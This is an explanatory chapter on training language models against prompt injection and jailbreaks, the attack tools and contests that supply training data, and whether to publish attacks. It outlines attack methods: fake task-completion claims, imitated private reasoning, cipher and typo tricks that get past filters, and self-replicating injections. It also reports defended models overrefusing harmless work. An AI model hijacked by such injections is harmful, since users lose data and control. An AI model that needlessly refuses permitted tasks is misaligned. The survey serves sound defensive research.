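Besides putting a blocklist or detector in front of a model, developers can change the model itself through adversarial training on collected attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with Gemini. How well it works depends partly on whether a model learns more from more attacks or from more attack families.

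### How an attack becomes a training example

*PIPETTE* sets out two common training methods. Both start with a task, such as summarizing an inbox, and an injection that has already worked on the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer runs the model on a clean inbox, records what it does, then plants the injection and trains the model to do the same thing anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the attacked task and receives a score:

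reward = 1 if the model finishes the user's task without carrying out the injection, and 0 otherwise

A model rewarded only for resisting injections could earn the reward by refusing every task. A third method, which produced Meta SecAlign, trains the model to prefer responses that do what the user asked over responses that follow the injected instructions.

A model trained only on jailbreaks paired with refusals may start refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Developers therefore add to the training data harmless requests with similar wording, paired with helpful answers.

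### A larger collection and a weaker defense

*PIPETTE* tested the assumption that a more successful attack tool produces better training data. It ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282.

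The researchers trained copies of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. One attack was static, and the other two could revise their text over about 250 tries per task. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
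|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in every setup except supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those setups hardly test the effect of collection size.

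The case therefore depends mostly on the gap between 19 and 11. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones on which static attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. This is weak evidence that training on extra attacks does harm, but it suggests that PISmith's 2,850 additional attacks helped little.

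The researchers think that both tools kept reusing a few tricks. A tool rewarded for each success may learn to tell the assistant that the user's task is already finished, then repeat that trick on task after task. Both tools also earned rewards for variety, but these rewards measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results learns from thousands of rewordings of a few attack families. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests remembering this when a vendor advertises tests against thousands of successful attacks.

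To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the assistant, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the ratings against human judgments, and the researchers don't claim that narrow coverage was the only cause of the weaker defense.

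### Rewarding new attack families

The proposed remedy gives the attack tool a bonus for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain:

bonus = 1 − (rating of how well known strategies explain the attack), or 0 if the attack fails

A successful attack rated 0.9 earns a bonus of only 0.1, while one rated 0.2 earns 0.8. The researchers update the list of strategies regularly and keep the old ones on it, so the tool can't earn the bonus by reusing them.

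On Qwen3-4B, the new tool's collection reached a coverage rating of about 0.60. Reinforcement learning on it left 8 of the 40 tasks open to hijacking, compared with 11 for RL-Hammer's collection and 19 for PISmith's. In the other three setups, between 1 and 4 tasks remained open. But the new collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks, so the study doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's and did no better. Training on equal-sized samples from all three would be a cleaner test.

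The full PIPETTE system also trains the model to check whether a document contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, it scores individual words by comparing how likely the model would be to write them if told to ignore the injection versus obey it. These scores give the model more guidance than a single score for the whole task, which is 0 both when the model obeys an injection and when it gives up.

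The table compares four models before and after this training. The static figures are averages over five attacks, and the adaptive figures are for the stronger of the two adaptive attacks on the 40 hard tasks.

| Model | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | not reported | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
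| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of performance on ordinary work. However, a small model wrote the adaptive attacks without instructions tailored to PIPETTE, and the researchers accept that a larger budget might beat the defense more often. The practice tasks also came from an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of its tools and attacker goals, so the test was partly familiar.

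### WildJailbreak and human-written tactics

Machines wrote the attacks in all three collections, so we can only infer that the lesson applies to public datasets of human-written attacks. People write repetitive attacks too. Tensor Trust's players, for example, copied the most successful ones. But a large group of people may try many more ideas than one attack tool.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each. It found 105,438 uses of tactics in about 17,000 prompts and grouped them into 5,688 distinct tactics. Each appeared about 19 times on average, so there was plenty of repetition, but there were still far more tactics than a short list could cover.

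The researchers used these tactics for both attack and defense. For attack, they had a language model combine several tactics to disguise a harmful request. This broke GPT-4's safeguards on 80% of test requests, compared with 79% for PAIR, an earlier attack tool. The new method was better at finding varied attacks, scoring 60% to PAIR's 45% on a measure of how reliably each tool could find up to five different working attacks on the same request.

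To help defend models, they released WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with model answers. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreaks built from the collected tactics, and harmless look-alikes of each. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general chat data plus different parts of the dataset. They had removed refusals from the chat data, which made the model in the first row unusually unsafe.

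| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests succeed | Jailbreaks from another collection succeed | WildJailbreak's test jailbreaks succeed | Harmless look-alikes of jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
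| Jailbreaks and their look-alikes only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

A model trained without the harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. It was also worse at resisting the other collection's jailbreaks than the model trained on all four types. Legitimate examples were an important part of the data, as they were for spam filters and injection detectors.

The protection carried over imperfectly to the other collection, whose jailbreaks worked 14.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for WildJailbreak's own test set. Those jailbreaks were shared templates written by people, and the chat logs probably contained similar tricks, so this tests the protection against a new source more than against new kinds of attack.

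More training data helped when the data was varied. Training on 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to get more than 95% of its responses right.

WildJailbreak can also still help attackers. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts more than 13,000 tactics in the public dataset and notes that the original method combines them at random, without learning from earlier successes. An attacker who learned from those successes could probably use the same dataset more effectively.

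### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

Large collections take time to build, and retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, but a company can update a separate detector much more frequently.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples such an update needs. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model generate up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and trained a detector on the results. On average across three models of the time, including GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of attacks using modified versions of the strategies by 93.6%.

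Much of the gain came from the machine-written variations. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the detector trained on the original examples alone and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variations. So rewordings can help a defender block a known attack and its close relatives. They may do much less against a different family of attacks, which is where *PIPETTE* suggests the large collections failed.

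The modified attacks in this test were fairly similar to the originals. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple substitution cipher or numeric codes, and its modified version used Morse code. Peng and colleagues found little increase in refusals of harmless requests, but they had trained the detector on harmless requests from the same source. They also warn that the method depends on noticing a successful jailbreak in time. It is poorly suited to cases where a single dangerous answer could cause serious harm, and attackers who know how it works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

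### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

More recent studies suggest that training carries over when new attacks exploit the same weaknesses or use the same tricks as the old ones. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examined models made up of many small networks, called experts, only some of which process each word. Training on one type of jailbreak gave partial protection against others, while training on a mixture gave nearly complete protection and carried over better to unfamiliar attacks. The experts most involved in different types of jailbreak overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but each type also involved some experts that the others did not. Repairing the shared experts helps against several types of attack at once but leaves the experts specific to each type exposed.

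*Active Attacks* (2025) provides more direct evidence that variety in the training attacks helps. Small models trained on the varied attacks from its tool blocked at least 97% of the attacks from other tools. Models trained on the other tools' attacks usually let through more than 30% of the attacks from its tool.

A tool can also produce useful training data by settling on a few tricks, if other attackers use the same ones. In *CHASE* (2026), an attack tool started without templates and used reinforcement learning to find which rewordings worked. Training on its attacks protected a model against a broader range of jailbreaks than training on fixed templates did. *CHASE* attributes this to the tool settling on ways of framing a request that are common across the jailbreak literature. The training also made the model refuse harmless requests for fiction and role-play that used those framings.

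In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had an attacking model pose as different people, such as doctors and students. Training on the resulting jailbreaks raised the share of attacks that a model recognized from 36% to 99%. But their follow-up test used new attacks from the same tool, so it can't show whether the protection carries over to attacks from other sources.

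Prompt injection provides a clearer case of protection that didn't fully carry over. Meta SecAlign's developers trained it on injections built from templates, and 32% of the replayed LLMail-Inject attacks still succeeded against it.

One result suggests that a model can learn to resist jailbreaks without training on any. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how words influence one another. A model trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless ones rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding both human-written and machine-generated jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. In both cases the model refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals.

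In the WildJailbreak experiment, by contrast, 57.5% of jailbreaks still worked after training on plain prompts. The models, tests and methods all differed, so it isn't clear what caused the gap. A method that teaches a model to recognize a harmful request under any disguise may need few examples of disguises. Such a method would help less with prompt injection, because the injected request, such as forwarding an email, is often harmless in itself and is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

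Piet and colleagues found that retraining a detector on its own labels isn't enough to catch completely new jailbreaks, because the detector has to recognize an attack before it can learn from it. Their second method attaches a suspected jailbreak to several questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar machine-generated attacks that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then supply the examples that a rapid response needs.

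### Refused and abandoned tasks

A defense can have a low attack success rate and still cause a serious loss of usefulness, as Attention Tracker did. In *PIPETTE*'s first experiment, supervised fine-tuning of Llama-8B on PISmith's attacks left only 8 of 40 tasks open to hijacking, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model finished from 40.2% to 16.5%.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) found that the drop in completed tasks ranged from negligible to almost total across published defenses. Training with SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign, reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 86.6% to 63.9% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 1.0% for a Mistral model. Both trained models refused to use their tools at the first step of nearly half the tasks, before they had read any outside text. Meta SecAlign completed 85.6% of the tasks, almost as many as the undefended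 Llama model.

Li and Zhao's results appear to count every task that didn't run out of steps as completed, so they may miss tasks that the model did badly. *PIPETTE* tested Meta SecAlign on the 97 AgentDojo tasks and found that it completed 29.9% of them, against 40.2% for the undefended model. It is therefore useful to check how a test defines a completed task when choosing a defense.

Models can also learn superficial signs of an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defenses relied on a text's position, its topic or particular trigger words, which led them to refuse harmless requests. Li and Zhao tested this with harmless technical documentation containing words such as "bypass" and "override". Models trained with SecAlign or a similar defense, StruQ, refused 25% to 71% of it.

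Legitimate work sometimes requires an assistant to act on what it reads. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to change a password. The undefended model finds the verification code with its tools and changes the password, while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the task on its own. Its training had repeatedly penalized it for following directions in outside text and had given it little practice at following legitimate ones.

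To correct this, Dhouib and colleagues had the model write its own practice tasks, including many that could be finished only by following such directions, and its own injections. They then trained a copy of the model to respond to each task with an injection as the original had responded without one. On the Gemma model, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 1 percentage point. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, was equally resistant but reduced task completion by 7 points. Dhouib and colleagues tested only static attacks, so they haven't shown that the model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

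## Attack collections that were withheld

Developers who train models on attacks want varied attacks that beat current models, and so do attackers. In 2026, two groups that had many such attacks kept most of them private. The organizers of a large prompt injection contest published about 1% of the successful attacks, and OpenAI described a model that writes injections but didn't release it.

### A contest with tiered access

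Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest in late 2025 with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one of these, the attack had to make the agent mark an urgent contract email as read and omit it from the user's summary.

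Contestants made 271,588 distinct attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates were much higher when counted by scenario, with contestants eventually beating Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. The per-attempt rates probably overstate the danger of a single real attempt, because contestants could read the conversation they were attacking and the organizers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters.

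The organizers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus. One contestant wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues didn't release everything, as the LLMail-Inject organizers had. They divided access as follows:

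| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scenarios and scoring code without the attacks, plus 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no closed model |
| Anyone who asks | A test against the 2,679 selected attacks |
| Partner companies | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight (downloadable) models |
| UK and US government AI institutes | Everything |

The 95 public attacks are of little use against a leading commercial product because the organizers chose ones that had failed on such products. For the same reason, defenders can learn little from them about the strongest attacks.

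This policy also limits sharing among companies. Only Anthropic and the two institutes receive the attacks that beat Opus, although they would have been useful to every other developer. Companies might be less willing to sponsor a contest that gave their competitors working attacks on their products.

To prevent misuse, the organizers also described the most widely successful templates only in outline. But their paper lists 27 strategies with success rates and prints excerpts from several attacks. They therefore published the ideas while withholding most of the text, and the LLMail-Inject organizers found that a capable language model can turn ideas into new attacks.

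### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its model that writes attacks, in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say they trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing.

In each round, a defending model works on an ordinary task, such as researching a report on the web. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as stealing a password, and one place to put its text, such as a search result. It tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if that version achieves the goal within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Both learn from the result, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different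 weaknesses made the attacks more varied. *PIPETTE* also found variety valuable in training data.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a rebuilt version of the contest, compared with 13% for people. Some of this gap comes from practicing on the target. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI turned into GPT-Red, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

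OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded against the trained model.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol version of the model) | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the rebuilt contest | Under 4% |
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks held out of training | 11% to 50% |
| Contestants' attacks from 2025 | 0% |

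The 0.05% was measured on attacks from the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, so it is weak evidence about other attackers. The third row reports a harder test, in which OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, excluded all coding-agent tasks from training, and tested on the stronger half. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, but the much higher failure rates suggest that the protection carried over only partly.

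The contest results are encouraging because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But the figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. The contestants' attacks predate GPT-5.6, so their failure shows that the model resists past attacks.

None of these tests measures how well the model would resist a later attacker or an outsider with different methods. In Damianakis and Psounis's preliminary tests, an adaptive attacker still often succeeded against the newer GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI had written in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

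OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that attackers can't use its abilities. In one experiment, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Published attacks become less useful as models change, but a model like GPT-Red can write new ones for each new target.

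### The argument for withholding

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer security experts often favor disclosure while armies favor secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
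| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

A map of an army's landmines is a case for military secrecy, because it would help the enemy a lot and outsiders could do little to improve the minefield. The information-sharing case is harder, because the defenders who need the information may have no safe way to receive it. The contest's organizers treated their strongest attacks as an information-sharing case and gave them to selected defenders.

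*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the two effects into conditions that are easier to check. It is about the misuse of AI research, such as using text generators to produce fake news, but most of the conditions also apply to attacks on AI systems.

Withholding an attack protects people only if attackers don't already have it. Other people already knew at least one of GPT-Red's best attacks. An early version of GPT-Red generated text that imitated the target model's private reasoning, which led the target to treat the attacker's plan as its own. Academic researchers found the same attack independently. Contestants had also used it in 2025, when it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies.

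A ready-made attack can still save an attacker a lot of work. Contestants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus but only 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a published attack saves more effort when the model it beats is harder to break. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that knowledge most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Finished attack text brings less skilled people into this group, while a description of a technique mainly helps people who can write their own attacks.

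Secrecy also lasts longer in some settings than in others. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) cites a RAND estimate that someone else has about a 5.7% chance per year of finding a secret software flaw, though the estimate depends heavily on the period studied. Prompt injections are probably easier to rediscover because testing a public assistant takes little effort. Swire argues that secrecy works poorly when attackers can probe a defense repeatedly and learn from the results. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the variable in his model for how much attackers learn from each attempt. Attackers who can practice on their own accounts learn a lot each time.

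The argument for withholding also depends on defenders gaining little from publication. This is plausible for OpenAI, which can generate its own attacks and show its attacking model reasoning that outsiders can't see. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that an earlier automated attacker had found a new class of injections against its Atlas browser agent, and that the company had retrained the agent in response. But small developers have no equivalent of GPT-Red, whose training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise expect large technology companies to be the defenders most able to make such discoveries on their own.

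Defenders who have the attacks may still be unable to stop them completely. A software patch can remove a flaw entirely, but training a model on prompt injections usually only makes them succeed less often. Publishing the injections then gives attackers text that still works some of the time.

The last condition is whether a fix can reach every user. OpenAI sent the retrained Atlas agent to all its users, but the maker of a downloadable model can't update the copies that other people run. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with a published flaw in master-key locks, which building owners could fix only by replacing the locks. Disclosing an attack after fixing it is therefore safer for hosted products than for downloaded models.

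Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication is riskier in AI than in software security, partly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason applies less to prompt injection, which exploits a model that its developer can change. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest asking which policy the whole field should follow.

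### What happened after software flaws became public

Researchers measured the effects of disclosing software flaws before they studied prompt injections. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe their 2012 study of data from 11 million computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Before then, 15 of the flaws had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

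These results support both sides. Attackers had known about the flaws for months, so secrecy hadn't protected the early victims, but far more attacks followed after disclosure. The study covers only flaws that were eventually disclosed, so it can't show how attacks would have grown otherwise.

Ransbotham and Mitra (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 companies to compare flaws that researchers announced publicly right away with flaws that researchers first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that the attacks also ended sooner and the total was about the same. They infer that publicity also led defenders to act faster.

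Newer data is less favorable to disclosure. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* examines the release of exploit code (a working attack on a flaw) using data from nearly 500 organizations. When the code came out before a patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organizations didn't fix the flaws any faster, and signatures for detecting the attacks took longer to appear. An earlier Cyentia analysis found a shift of 47 days. It estimated that attackers had the advantage for 12 of the first 15 months when exploit code came first, while defenders had it for about 8 of 15 when the patch came first.

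Flaws with public exploit code also had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. The code may not have caused all of the difference, since a flaw in popular software attracts both attackers and people who write exploit code. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites estimates that attackers exploit only about 15% of disclosed flaws.

Ransbotham and Mitra studied the timing of a flaw's disclosure, while Cyentia studied the timing of a working attack's release. Both results could be right if a warning helps defenders and working code mostly helps attackers. If the same is true of prompt injections, researchers should describe a new attack family quickly but wait before releasing working injection text. This is only an inference, since the two studies also used different data and nobody has run a comparable study on injections.

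Software researchers can usually wait for a patch before publishing an attack, but prompt injection may never have a complete one. Anyone who delays publication therefore needs another condition for publishing, such as a fixed date or a low success rate on the models people currently use.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can't train on withheld attacks, and they can't fully check a result that depends on a private attacker. Independent checks matter because Nasr and colleagues showed that defenses that do well in their developers' own tests often fail in other people's. Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, but they can't repeat the test that produced the 0.05% figure.

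Public data at least lets everyone test defenses against the same attacks. One of OpenAI's six tests of direct injections used the published attacks from Tensor Trust, and it was the only external benchmark among the six. Sam Toyer, who led the Tensor Trust study, is also a lead author of the GPT-Red paper.

Withholding attacks hurts small developers most, especially those who build on open-weight models, which were generally easier to attack in the contest. The selected attacks worked on Qwen 53% of the time and on Opus 2.5% of the time. A small company using Qwen can download the 95 public attacks and request a test on the full set. The test would show how often its product fails, but without the text of the withheld attacks, the company would have little to learn from or train on.

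The public scenarios and scoring code are more useful to someone who can already generate attacks. OpenAI could rebuild the contest and fill it with new injections from GPT-Red. University researchers can do something similar with smaller attack tools, but they may find fewer attacks that work on the strongest models.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that, apart from its effects on security, openness advances science and lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, which helps hold the laboratories accountable. Publication could therefore be worthwhile even if it helped attackers slightly more than defenders.

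### Ways to release attacks

Researchers who have a collection of attacks can choose from several kinds of release, or combine them.

| Release | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | LLMail-Inject | Anyone can train on the data and check results | Attackers get working text too |
| Delayed | The larger GPT-2 models in 2019 | Defenders have time to prepare | The material may be out of date or copied by then |
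| Partial | The 2025 contest's public files | Outsiders can build their own tests | The strongest attacks are missing |
| Vetted | The same contest's data for companies and institutes | Chosen defenders get current attacks | Someone has to decide who qualifies |

Delaying release works only if others can't easily reproduce the material. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, two students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. GPT-Red would be much harder to copy because of the computing power it took.

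The contest gives a rough idea of how much less useful attacks become when publication is delayed. The selected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. If the organizers had waited for the new model before publishing, the attacks would have worked about two-thirds less often against the latest Gemini. The delay would not have protected people still running older downloaded models, and defenders would have received older training data.

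Wallace and colleagues combined delay with partial release. They printed a few of GPT-Red's attacks with responses showing that GPT-5.6 resisted them. Some of these attacks had worked on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so printing them still carried some risk for anyone using those models.

A description without any attack text can also help defenders. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a kind of injection that agents copied into their own emails and files during simulations. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and planned to train future models against such attacks. Outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write or send things, and a company can follow that advice without seeing an example of the attack.

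Vetted release gives current attack text to some of the people who can use it, but it depends on trusting them. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that the line between good and bad recipients is blurry, and that information is hard to keep secret once anyone has it. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but a short list favors large companies over small ones.

OpenAI could help small developers without releasing GPT-Red by running it on their products and giving each developer only the attacks that worked. That would resemble the contest's arrangement with its partner companies. But OpenAI would have to vet applicants, because a dishonest one could submit a well-defended product just to collect the attacks that beat it. In the contest, attacks that beat the strongest model also worked most widely on other models.

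## Do real attackers use published attacks?

Three kinds of evidence could show that attackers use published attacks. Investigators might find published text copied into a real attack, attacks might increase soon after publication, or people who couldn't have written an attack themselves might succeed with a published one.

All three are easy to misread. Text that matches a dataset may come from a forum that the dataset's makers also copied. Attacks may increase because more companies are running AI agents worth attacking. A novice who succeeds with a published jailbreak might have managed without it.

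Experiments could answer part of this question. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. Researchers could give a public collection of jailbreaks to a random half of a similar group and measure how much it helped. To test the effect of releasing a dataset, they could track whether the attack families in it become more common than families that were equally common before the release but were left out. Without such comparisons, the evidence comes from forums, websites and AI companies' observations of their own users.

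### Jailbreaks shared online in 2022–2023

Early jailbreakers had their own ways of sharing attacks. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They found 425 on Reddit, 469 on the chat platform Discord and 509 on websites for sharing prompts. Only two came from open datasets, although both datasets they searched were small, general collections of prompts.

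Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active one posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues were therefore mostly republishing what attackers already had, but a third of their collection came from invitation-only Discord servers. Publication may have given those jailbreaks a wider audience, including defenders.

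To see how long the jailbreaks kept working, Shen and colleagues tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model answered a question that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 jailbreaks from the largest families | 129 other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
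| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the prohibited topics included legal and financial advice. When asked about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the time without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than one asked directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak that used to work. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which probably reacted to the text of the jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreaks were public, so OpenAI could have collected them as easily as the researchers did.

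The safeguard was easy to get around. Adding typos to 5% of the words in jailbreaks from the largest families raised their average success rate from 10% to 39%. Three of the rarer jailbreaks, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. An attacker on the right Discord server might therefore not have needed to revise anything, though one who knew only the most popular jailbreaks would have had to.

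### Injections on the open web

Researchers can search the web for injections planted on pages, but not for jailbreaks typed into a chatbot. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

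They added about 3,300 injections from two services that scan the internet for connected servers, then labeled each of the 15,387 injections in the combined set with one or more purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
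| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to keep AI companies from collecting their content. Many of the people responsible therefore weren't attackers in the usual sense.

Most of the injections were simple. About 99% directly told the AI to do a different task. Most were also hidden from human readers, which takes little skill because a site's operator can put the text in a part of the server's response that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages in four different formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%).

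It is hard to tell how many of these injections came from public templates. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, but four of the ten most widespread each appeared on a single host, where one operator had probably repeated the same text across many pages. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host. A thousand people may have copied it, or one company or software package may have put it there.

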